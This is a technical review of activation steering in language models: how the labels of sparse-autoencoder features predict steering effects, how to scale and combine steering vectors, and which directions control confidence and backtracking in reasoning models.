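They labelled one of their Qwen3-1.7B features "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the responses that activate it most begin with statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 responses to each question at every coefficient. For scale, activations at this layer average about 1,600 in length on the prompts. The table also gives vocabulary variety relative to unsteered text, and the share of responses with intact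 wording, meaning a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence.

| Coefficient | Responses with a disclaimer | Relative variety | Intact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Subtracting the vector reduces disclaimers, as expected from its label, but adding it also reduces them, from 87.5% to 0%. At +500, the model often adopts a contemplative voice instead. When asked whether it was sentient, it wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection".

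Damage to the text weakens this result considerably. At +1000 no response had intact wording, so the 0% mostly reflects broken text. At +500 only 12 of 96 were intact, and most of the others kept repeating phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report these problems themselves, and add that the usual automatic check, which looks for very short responses and immediate repetition, flagged nothing at +500. A second common check, how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, can favor broken text, because repetitive text is easier to predict than a genuine change of voice.

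Gemma-2-2B, which has a feature with a similar label, provides a cleaner example. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of responses written as "we" rose from 5.6% without steering to 100%. The text was as varied as before, and 88.9% of responses were intact. However, this case contradicts the label less than the Qwen case does, because subtracting a disclaimer feature did reduce disclaimers, although the label didn't indicate what would replace them.

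The Qwen label may also have been a poor one from the start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Claude Opus 4.7 four of the unsteered responses that activate the feature most and asked for a description. In two separate runs, it described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and did not mention disclaimers. "Introspective reflection" would have predicted the contemplative voice fairly well, but not that the steered model would also use this voice for recipes and car engines. The activating texts could not have shown this, because they all answer introspective questions. Two runs on the steered text both produced the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic".

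It is unclear how common such switches are. In a sweep of 50 Qwen features, a rule fixed in advance flagged one, which turned out to be repeated tokens. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature. At the strengths that change Qwen's tone, its text is already losing coherence, so the sweep had little chance of finding a clean switch. Some labels did predict the effect. Adding a feature labelled "humans creating art" raised the rate of philosophical vocabulary steadily from 50.0% to 98.6%, with only a slight decline at the highest setting.

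### Features that matter together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The labels suggest that removing all three should have no effect on a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting any one of them at a coefficient of 500 left recipes readable, but when they subtracted all three at once, the model produced a "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" with the layout of a recipe and invented codes in place of some of the content. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 responses.

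The three vectors added together are about 1.9 times as long as one, so the combination might work only because it pushes the model harder. As a control, the experimenters pushed the model about equally far in 50 random directions. The search flagged 6 of 2,400 responses, and on inspection at most one contained a code of this kind. They also subtracted five other sets of three features, matched for length, and found no codes in 360 responses. The effect therefore depends on which directions are used.

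Random pushes also damaged Qwen's responses. They reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, and the usual check for broken text flagged 8.5% of the responses, against 4.2% with the combined features. The control therefore shows that direction affects the kind of damage on Qwen, but it doesn't show that random directions do less damage. On the other two models, the amount of damage also differed. Adding three Gemma features together broke 58.3% of responses to practical requests such as the recipe, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%.

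It is less certain whether the features matter only in combination. A fair test compares the combination with a single feature pushed equally hard. On Qwen, subtracting the philosophy feature alone at double strength produced codes in 1 of 90 responses, which is fewer than the combination produced, but not decisively so. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single feature damaged 3 of 24 responses and three together damaged 5 of 24, so most of the apparent joint effect there may come from the strength of the push. On all three models, though, pushing along these features damages unrelated tasks in ways one would not expect from their labels.

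### Removing one feature in many contexts

A label would be most useful if the feature had the same effect wherever it was active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in July 2026 by removing features instead of adding them. They used the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. For each context in which a feature is active, they run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that feature, and subtract:

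Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

With up to 64 contexts per feature, this gives a cloud of vectors, each with one number for every token in the vocabulary. They scale each vector to length 1, call the results v₁ to vₙ, and compute the average cosine similarity between different contexts:

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ vᵢ · vₖ, summed over all i ≠ k

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. If removing a feature changed their logits by (−2, 0) in one context and (−4, 0) in another, C would be 1, because only the size of the effect differs. If the changes in three contexts were (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, 0), C would be −1/3, and no single direction would describe them. The experimenters always remove a vector that points along the feature's decoder vector, so any difference in the direction of the logit changes must come from how the later layers process the removal in each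 context.

Hoang and colleagues compare two groups of features. Value-like features are associated with a stored fact and came from a task about which country a city is in. Pointer-like features are associated with an operation, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier pattern or applying a made-up rule from the prompt. They selected features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples. Translating words involves both an operation and stored knowledge, but they count that task's features as pointer-like.

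The table shows how many features had effects along one consistent direction and how many had a looser structure that a few directions could describe. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

| Features | Number tested | One direction | Looser structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) |
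| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) |

Almost no feature in either group had a single consistent effect. In the last column, value-like features often showed some structure, but pointer-like ones hardly ever did. The effects of most remaining features were too scattered to summarise or fitted none of the patterns the experimenters tested for.

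This makes sense for the pointer-like features, because a feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits must change. These features can still be important. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together from one SAE, accuracy on a task of matching words to labels fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average. "Copies the earlier word" could be an accurate name for such a feature, but nobody could use it to predict which tokens a steering vector would promote without knowing the prompt.

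Jørgensen and Hansen could steer with features for alcohol and dinosaurs, even though single directions are so rare, because the two studies set very different standards. A judge accepts any text about dinosaurs, so a feature could promote "fossil" in one context and "Rex" in another and still get the top score. The same feature might fail the test of a consistent direction, which compares the logits of the whole vocabulary. Removing a feature where it is already active is also different from adding it where it isn't. Finally, the finding that single directions are rare comes from one layer in the middle of one small model, while Arad and colleagues found that the features with the most direct effect on the output are mostly in later layers.

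### When a label is a safe guide

A label that describes only what activates a feature is a guess about what steering with it will do, and often a poor one. The safest labels are those that someone has tested by steering, at about the strength and on the kind of text planned for the next use. Testing also requires reading some of the output, because the disclaimer experiment would have looked much more convincing with only the standard automatic check. Features that will be changed together need to be tested together, on tasks unrelated to their labels.

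Some labels are more likely than others to predict what a direction does, even when no one has tested them. A label that names a broad topic, such as baseball, is a reasonable guide if the feature is active on little else and comes from a fairly late layer. Labels that name tones or attitudes need more caution, because a small change in settings can produce a different tone. A label that names an operation, such as copying, may be correct but still not help predict the text.

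Researchers may be able to predict how well a feature will steer before they try it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how much it disturbed other features, for 300 features in each of four models. Simple statistics that need no steering, such as how close a feature's vector lies to its neighbours, predicted both better than the feature's frequency or typical activity did. But the most useful statistic differed from model to model, and the predictions were weak for Gemma-2-2B. When Duan used them to choose features, the chosen ones were both more consistent and less disruptive only in GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B they disturbed other features less but were no more consistent. These predictions can shorten the list of candidate features, but they don't show whether the features'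 labels are right.

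## Can a direction be turned up, turned down and combined with others?

Researchers usually turn a direction up by adding more of it to the model's activations, but they also edit activations in other ways. *SteeringControl* (2025), an evaluation that also tests behaviours the steering was not meant to change, lists addition and ablation (removing a component) as basic operations.

### Five ways to edit an activation

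If v has length 1, then h · v is the component of the activation h along v. Four of the edits change only this component.

Add: h' = h + a v

Clamp to t: h' = h + (t − h · v) v

Remove: h' = h − (h · v) v

Cap at m: h' = h − max(0, h · v − m) v

In the hypothetical three-number model, the cheerfulness direction v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two tokens have activations (2, −1, 2) and (3, 4, 2). The table shows each token's component along v after each edit.

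| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 5 |
| Add 2v | 2.4 | 7 |
| Clamp to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 3 | 0.4 | 3 |

Clamping to 3 makes the first token more cheerful and the second less cheerful. Because a clamp can amplify a feature in one context and suppress it in another, Duan avoided clamping when measuring whether a feature has a consistent effect. A cap changes only the tokens that exceed it, so it is useful for stopping a chatbot from drifting out of its usual persona without affecting ordinary text. Removing a direction pushes each activation in proportion to how much of that direction it already contains. ZhiW (2026) points out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that some changes to a model's weights also amount to a push that depends linearly on the activation.

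The fifth edit exchanges two components. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use it on pairs of J-lens vectors, such as those for two countries. If v and w have length 1 and are at right angles, the swap is

h' = h + (h · w − h · v)(v − w)

Swapping an activation's components along "France" and "China" changes them from 5 and 1 to 1 and 5, and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors the same. If the two vectors are not at right angles to each other, the experimenter must first solve for both coordinates together. The activation determines the size of the change, so the experimenter has no coefficient to choose.

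### Why a coefficient is not a shared unit

The coefficient used when adding a direction has to suit the length of the model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured this length in three models and chose a different range of coefficients for each. For each model, the table shows the largest coefficient as a share of the average length, and the effect of adding a vector of that size at right angles to an activation of average length.

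| Model | Average length | Largest coefficient | Share of length | New length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% | × 1.18 | 32° |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 52% | × 1.13 | 27° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 29% | × 1.04 | 16° |

Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length, which for Qwen is √(1577² + 1000²), or about 1,867. That is 1.18 times the average length of 1,577. A coefficient of 10 is large for Llama, but in Qwen it is only 0.6% of the average length.

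Dividing by the average activation length helps, but it is not enough. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with one feature at a coefficient of −1000, activations grew by a factor of 1.57, not the 1.18 expected from the average length of 1,577. They attribute this to generated tokens, whose activations average only about 840 in length, which would give a factor of about 1.56. But they also state that they measured the factor on prompt tokens, so the explanation doesn't quite fit. A few prompt tokens with very long activations may have raised the average, while most were much shorter. The first token is a likely candidate, since its activation often has an unusual length in Qwen and Llama models. Under either explanation, the coefficient was a much larger push for a typical token than the average suggested.

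### Angle and length

Experimenters can also specify the strength of a push as an angle. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe an activation by its length r and by c, its cosine similarity with the steering direction. To bring the cosine to a target γ by addition, a token needs the coefficient

a = r (γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

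If c is 0 and γ is 0.5, the coefficient needed is about 0.58 r. At the average lengths in the table, that is about 910 for Qwen, 446 for Gemma and 20 for Llama. The largest coefficient is about 45 times the smallest, but all three turn the activation by 30 degrees.

Rotation reaches the same angle while keeping the length under separate control:

h' = β r (γ v + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here w is the unit vector along the component of h perpendicular to v. With β = 1 the activation keeps its original length, and with β = 1.2 it becomes 20% longer.

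Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits: addition with a fixed coefficient, the same addition followed by rescaling to the original length, addition with a coefficient calculated for each token, rotation to a fixed cosine, rotation by a fixed angle, and rotation with an adjustable β. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Every edit used the same difference of means, applied three quarters of the way through the network.

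They also trained classifiers to detect the concepts. Scaling all activations to length 1 hardly affected accuracy, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing. Models could still represent a stronger feature with a longer vector, because lengthening one vector in a sum also turns the sum toward it.

Length still affected how well the steered model worked. With a target cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping their length fixed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case passages from Wikipedia. Scores for the steered trait changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. A larger increase may work even better, because 20% was the largest tested and gave the lowest perplexity in every split of the data. But rescaling activations after adding a direction with a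 fixed coefficient made little difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information unrelated to the concept. But multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 enlarges the concept and everything else equally. Another possible explanation is that each later layer normalises the stream before processing it, so the layer's output does not grow with the stream. Later layers would then have less influence on a lengthened activation and be less likely to make a disturbance worse. Testing this would require steering at several depths, but they steered at only one in each model.

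If a paper reported the angle and the change in length, another team could reproduce the geometry of a push, but they might not get the same change in behaviour, particularly in a different model.

### Little effect, a useful range, then broken text

As the coefficient rises, steering usually has little visible effect at first, then has the intended effect, and eventually ruins the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern from a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and whose logits depend linearly on the activation.

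For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Up to a constant, a perfectly trained model's logits are log-probabilities. Adding a times the difference of means therefore adds a M(z) to the logit of z, apart from a constant, and the new probability is proportional to

p(z) exp(a M(z))

As a increases, the log-probability of z changes at the rate M(z) − M̄, where M̄ is the average of M under the model's current probabilities. Probability moves toward tokens with high M, so M̄ rises too. A token's probability rises until M̄ exceeds its M and then falls, unless its M is the highest, in which case it keeps rising.

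Take a hypothetical vocabulary of three tokens: "table" with M = 0, "nice" with M = 1 and "joyful" with M = 2.

| Coefficient | "table" | "nice" | "joyful" | "nice" or "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 42% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% | 71% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% | 98% |

As the coefficient increases, the probability of "nice" rises and then falls, while the probability of a cheerful word of either kind approaches 100%. In the useful range, cheerful words are common and several remain likely, but at high coefficients one word takes nearly all the probability.

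Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate how steering affects the model's prediction loss on its training data. A perfectly trained model already minimises this loss, so steering in either direction increases it. When the coefficient a is near zero, the increase is proportional to a², so a small coefficient raises the loss very little, and doubling it roughly quadruples the increase. For very large coefficients, they analyse an actual transformer. Its layers normalise their inputs, so their outputs stay bounded while a v keeps growing. In the limit, v alone determines the logits, and the prompt has no effect.

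They tested these predictions on eleven models, using twelve concepts that included joy, depression, evil and mathematics. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model judge them. The curves of concept frequency against strength were mostly S-shaped, though some dipped where punctuation, such as a dash, became the most likely token. Loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for the joy vector included "ecstatic" and "laughter", but those for the lying vector included "truth" and "thieves".

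The theory explains the shape of the curve but doesn't specify which coefficient to use for a new vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the coefficient at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching smaller ones for the one that makes the concept appear most while keeping the loss acceptable. The peak for each token also depends on the prompt, so one coefficient is unlikely to be best for every prompt.

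### Predicting the strength and the side effects

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how large a steering coefficient an SAE feature needs. They steered with each of a set of refusal-related features at coefficients from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They compared this coefficient with the feature's neighbour density, its average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest decoder vectors.

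Features in crowded regions tended to need smaller coefficients. If two decoder vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, pushing 5 units along one also moves the activation 3 units along the other. When the neighbouring features also promote refusal, this extra movement helps bring the model to the threshold.

The rank correlation between density and the required coefficient was strongest in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55. In Gemma-2-2B it was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and close to zero at layer 24, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was about −0.2. On Qwen3-8B, geometry helped predict whether a feature would reach the threshold, but not which of the responsive features would reach it first. Even in the better cases, geometry could only rank features roughly and predicted almost nothing about the coefficient itself. Measurement error may have weakened the correlations, since the coefficients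 were widely spaced and the keyword test caught only 57.5% of refusals.

These coefficients are hard to compare between papers. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, the median feature needed a coefficient of 3. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients up to 400 in the same model and layer, with features from the same public collection. A push of 3 would be less than half a percent of the average length they measured, which seems too little to change how often a model refuses. The two teams probably scaled their vectors differently, although both write the edit as h plus a coefficient times a vector.

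A feature that is cheap to steer may also have more side effects, because a push that moves its neighbours can change things other than refusal. Khan and colleagues did not test this, but Duan gives a similar argument. For a small push, the change in a later feature j is approximately

a (∇φⱼ · d)

where d is the decoder vector of the steered feature and ∇φⱼ is the direction to which feature j is most sensitive. If d has a substantial component along many such directions, steering disturbs many features. In GPT-2, crowding was in fact the best predictor of how cleanly a feature steered. But Duan measured side effects at a coefficient of only 1, applied to a single token. They could be quite different at the strengths people use to change a whole response.

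### Curved paths

Addition moves every activation in the same straight line, while rotation follows an arc. Some researchers think the path should bend to fit the data. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that a straight push can take an activation away from the region the model normally uses.

To look for curvature, they trained small networks to compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their codes. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and they varied with the concept. This is weaker evidence of curvature than it seems, because the two distances are in different units. If the network stretched all distances between codes by a factor of 5 when reconstructing them, the ratio would be 5 even on a flat surface.

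One steering method uses kernel principal component analysis, which represents each activation by combinations of its numbers, such as squares and products. The method computes a difference of means in this new space and takes a straight step along it. It then converts the result back into an ordinary activation and restores what the conversion left out. The straight step usually becomes a curve in the original space.

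On artificial data with adjustable curvature, the method had a clear advantage over straight steering only when the curvature was high, where it strayed about a third as far from the data. On Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, it outperformed straight steering on several behavioural traits, such as choosing power-seeking answers, and improved the results for many emotional tones.

Curved steering is harder to share than straight steering, which another team can reproduce with only a vector and a coefficient. In curved steering, the change to an activation depends on where that activation starts, and the coefficient is the number of steps taken in the transformed space. To reproduce it, another team would need the original activations or enough information to rebuild the transformation.

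### Combining vectors

Suppose someone wants text that is both cheerful and formal. The obvious method is to add both vectors:

h' = h + a v + b w

If v and w have length 1 and cosine similarity c, adding av + bw to an activation changes its component along v by a + bc and its component along w by b + ac. With a and b both 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, each component rises by 8, which is more than intended. Reducing both coefficients to 3.125 brings the increases back to 5. This corrects for the overlap between the directions, but later layers may still respond differently to steering along both at once than to steering along each alone.

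A model with more concepts than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* illustrates this with three independent concepts in a plane. If their vectors are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so a push of 2 along one concept moves the activation by −1 along each of the others. Models have thousands of dimensions, so the overlap between any two concepts can be much smaller, though not necessarily zero. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a limited set of examples can mix other factors into the extracted vectors. The vectors for cheerfulness and formality may therefore overlap even if the model represents the two separately.

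Any test of a combination also has to control for the length of the combined vector. The sum of three equally long vectors at right angles is about 1.73 times as long as each one, and the sum of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three Qwen features was slightly longer because they overlap. Adding this sum at a coefficient of 500 put philosophical vocabulary in 88.9% of responses to practical requests such as recipes, while adding the philosophy feature alone at the same coefficient put it in none. When they doubled the single feature's coefficient to 1000, so that the two added vectors were about equally long, the rate rose to 55.6%. The greater length therefore explains a large part of the difference. Both the sum and the doubled feature also made the text so repetitive that the results show only a change in vocabulary, not coherent recipes with a philosophical theme.

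Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026) as evidence that steering for several concepts at once is hard to make reliable, although both groups also suggest improvements. Postmus and Abreu (2024) replace each vector with a "conceptor", a matrix that describes the region occupied by a set of activations as an ellipsoid. Applying it keeps the parts of an activation that fit the region and shrinks the rest. Conceptors can be combined with logical operations such as AND, which is closer than adding two vectors to what someone means by asking for text that is cheerful and formal.

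A single name may also cover more than one direction. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same pushes to four models as they answered questionnaires about taking risks and as they performed risky tasks. The directions that controlled how the models described themselves were largely separate from those that controlled their choices. Someone who turns up "risk-taking" and checks only the questionnaire could therefore miss whether the model's choices changed.

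### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments designed to break the rules that make steering vectors look like adjustable, combinable parts. In one, he trained a single vector v and found four coefficients, each of which makes v steer the model for a different task and not for the other three. One task is to write with negative sentiment, which he chose over positive sentiment because ordinary responses already tend to be somewhat positive. An objective for such a vector can add up one loss per task, each at its own strength:

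L(v) = L₁(a₁v) + L₂(a₂v) + L₃(a₃v) + L₄(a₄v)

Each loss rewards the desired responses for its task and penalises unnecessary changes to the model's output. If lengthening a vector always strengthened the same feature, no vector could do well on all four losses.

In the other experiment, he trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer for their own task. Their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either. It does not produce both of the original behaviours, so adding vectors does not always combine their features.

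Hewitt concludes that neither rule is safe to rely on. The experiments refute the claim that the rules hold for every direction that steers a model well. He also takes the experiments as evidence that models process directions in a highly nonlinear way, but this does not follow. In the example with three tokens, the logits depended linearly on the activation, yet the most likely word was "table" at coefficient 0, "nice" at 2 and "joyful" at 4. The sum of two vectors can behave the same way. Suppose three words start out equally likely, and two vectors change their logits as follows.

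| Vector added | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | +6 | −6 | +4 |
| v₂ | −6 | +6 | +4 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | +8 |

The first vector favours A and the second favours B, but their sum favours C. Each vector also promotes C, but a stronger effect hides this when the vector is used alone. Hewitt's tasks concern whole responses from a deep network, so his vectors may work differently. Still, the example shows that vectors can fail to combine as their names suggest even when the arithmetic is linear.

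The example also clarifies the objection that Hewitt's trained vectors are unnatural. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could say that v₁ was a mixture of several features rather than the direction for A, and that the rules apply only to features. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined which vectors count as natural. This then becomes a practical problem, because without a test that separates features from mixtures, a researcher who has just computed a steering vector cannot tell whether the rules apply to it.

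In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors represent the concepts they are named after. If they do, breaking a vector down into SAE features should turn up the feature with the same name. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts, with four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. This suggests that ordinary steering vectors may be mixtures too. However, the test depends on the SAE labels being right, and many of the concepts came from AxBench, whose labels are often poor.

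Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear, and that classifiers and additive steering work surprisingly well. His experiments do not contradict the weak form of the hypothesis. They also cannot show how often the rules fail, because he used training to search for vectors that break them, and there are many possible vectors to find when each has several thousand numbers. But similar changes also occur with vectors that nobody designed to produce them. For example, the Gemma feature labelled as a disclaimer came from an ordinary SAE, and subtracting it made the model write as "we".

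## What do directions for reasoning control?

Most of the directions so far change the topic or tone of an answer. Researchers have also looked for directions that change how a model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. It then writes a marker that ends the trace and gives its answer.

Such a model might answer 17 × 24 with "398", then write "Wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so it's 408". The model is backtracking, which means returning to an earlier step to check or replace it. Expressed uncertainty is text such as "I'm not sure this is right", whether or not a check follows. A model is looping, or repeating itself, when it keeps writing the same lines, sometimes until it runs out of tokens. The word "Wait" can introduce any of these, so counting it cannot separate useful checks from loops.

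### From labelled steps to a vector

Researchers usually find a direction for one of these habits with another difference of means. They collect traces, split them into steps (often sentences), and have people or another model label each step with the habit it shows. For backtracking, they then subtract the average activation at all other steps from the average at backtracking steps.

The choice of token matters because an activation inside the sentence that begins with "Wait" partly reflects the word itself, while one at the end of the previous sentence can only reflect the text before "Wait". The choice of comparison steps also matters, because if backtracking mostly happens late in a trace, v may partly represent how late a step occurs.

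Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, extracted vectors for reasoning habits such as backtracking, estimating uncertainty and testing examples. They applied each vector to DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on 50 reasoning tasks they had not used before. Adding a vector made its habit more common, and subtracting it made the habit rarer. Most of the habits also had clearly different directions. These results are good evidence that the vectors control the habits, but they don't show what else the vectors control. For example, a vector that made the model doubt itself would also increase backtracking, and counting backtracking steps would not distinguish it from a vector that controlled only backtracking.

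### Confidence and backtracking

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on three sets of maths problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions, using three open models with 32 billion parameters (Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen). They studied what happens after an answer proposal, a sentence in which the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. Much of the backtracking in these models therefore returns to the same answer.

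Cheng and colleagues made two kinds of vector. They computed the commitment vector from labelled steps, taking the average activation at a trace's last proposal and subtracting the average at earlier proposals, after which the model kept reasoning.

The experimenters built the confidence vector from the model's ratings of its own confidence, without labels for backtracking. After each proposal, they added the start of a sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The score was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 8 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, the score would be 7.2. They took 100 proposals with scores above the median and 100 with scores below it, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the added text. Vectors from the five sets of questions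 had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 within each model, and the direction remained similar when the experimenters changed the scale to 1 to 100 or to "low", "medium" and "high".

They first steered only the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next token was a word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Such words follow at least half of the earlier proposals but only about 2% of final ones. In a separate test they steered the model's stated confidence. The table shows the difference in each measure between adding and subtracting the best vector of each kind.

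| Model | Vector | Probability of a backtracking word (percentage points) | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
| R1 Distill | Commitment | 81.4 | 0.6 |
| R1 Distill | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |

The confidence vector changed backtracking about as much as the commitment vector, which was made for that purpose, but the commitment vector had much less effect on stated confidence. Measuring backtracking alone would have made the two vectors look equivalent, even though they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 near the layers where the confidence vector worked best.

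Steering one token is a limited test, so Cheng and colleagues also let the models continue from earlier proposals while steering every new token. Adding the confidence vector shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the experimenters picked coefficients that kept it close to its original level.

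In normal use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear, so the experimenters also steered from the first token, with a small coefficient of 0.1, or started after the model had written 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, steered from the start | Length | Accuracy, steered after 5,000 tokens | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −2.3 points | −15.2% | −0.7 points | −7.1% |
| Qwen 3 | −0.4 points | −8.4% | +0.4 points | −3.0% |
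| R1 Distill | −1.2 points | −20.0% | −0.7 points | −10.4% |

Some of the losses were larger on hard problems. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, steering from the start lowered Olmo's accuracy from 80.8% to 75.8%, while delayed steering lowered it to 79.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where it ought to backtrack. That is plausible, but R1 Distill scored lower on the AIME with delayed steering than with steering from the start. The competition has only 30 problems, so with four attempts at each, a five-point drop is a difference of six correct answers out of 120.

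These accuracy figures are net changes. A fall of 2.3 points could mean that 23 answers in every thousand went from right to wrong, or that 73 did while 50 others went from wrong to right. In the second case, steering would be interfering with the reasoning far more than the net change indicates. Many such changes seem unlikely when steering starts after a proposal, though, because most traces never contain a second answer.

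### Which name fits?

"Confidence" has more support than "backtracking" as a name for the first vector. The logit lens links its positive end in Olmo to words like "flawless" and its negative end to words like "questionable". For the commitment vector, the negative end gives "However" and "But". Steering with the confidence vector also changed the wording of the proposals themselves. On one competition problem, Olmo had proposed 107 and immediately begun to doubt it. With the vector added, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, and stopped. (The answer was 107.)

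But the experimenters measured confidence by what the model said when asked, which may not be what makes it stop. In some traces, the model writes about how long it has spent and then settles for an answer. In R1 Distill, how far an activation pointed along the confidence vector had no correlation with whether the proposal was the last one, although the correlation was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen. Adding the vector still changed R1 Distill's behaviour, so steering with a direction can change a behaviour that the direction doesn't normally control.

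Fewer backtracking words do not always mean that a model stops reasoning sooner. One-token steering reduced the probability of a backtracking word much more than appending a confident sentence to a proposal did, but all three models closed their reasoning within 128 tokens more often after the appended sentence.

"Stated confidence" is probably the most accurate name for this vector, because the vector changes stated confidence and the commitment vector largely does not. "Backtracking" describes one of its effects, but, as with the pointer-like features, readers can't predict the next text from the name of an operation. Neither name implies that the answer is more likely to be right.

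### Astra's edit to a looping model

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, loops so often that 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, hit a 32,768-token limit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths by editing its weights without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

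They present this as a sign that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Astra wrote Python programs in this experiment rather than working from the raw numbers, and that it could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, recognised the method as ordinary steering, and ZhiW and three co-authors later worked out the equivalence.

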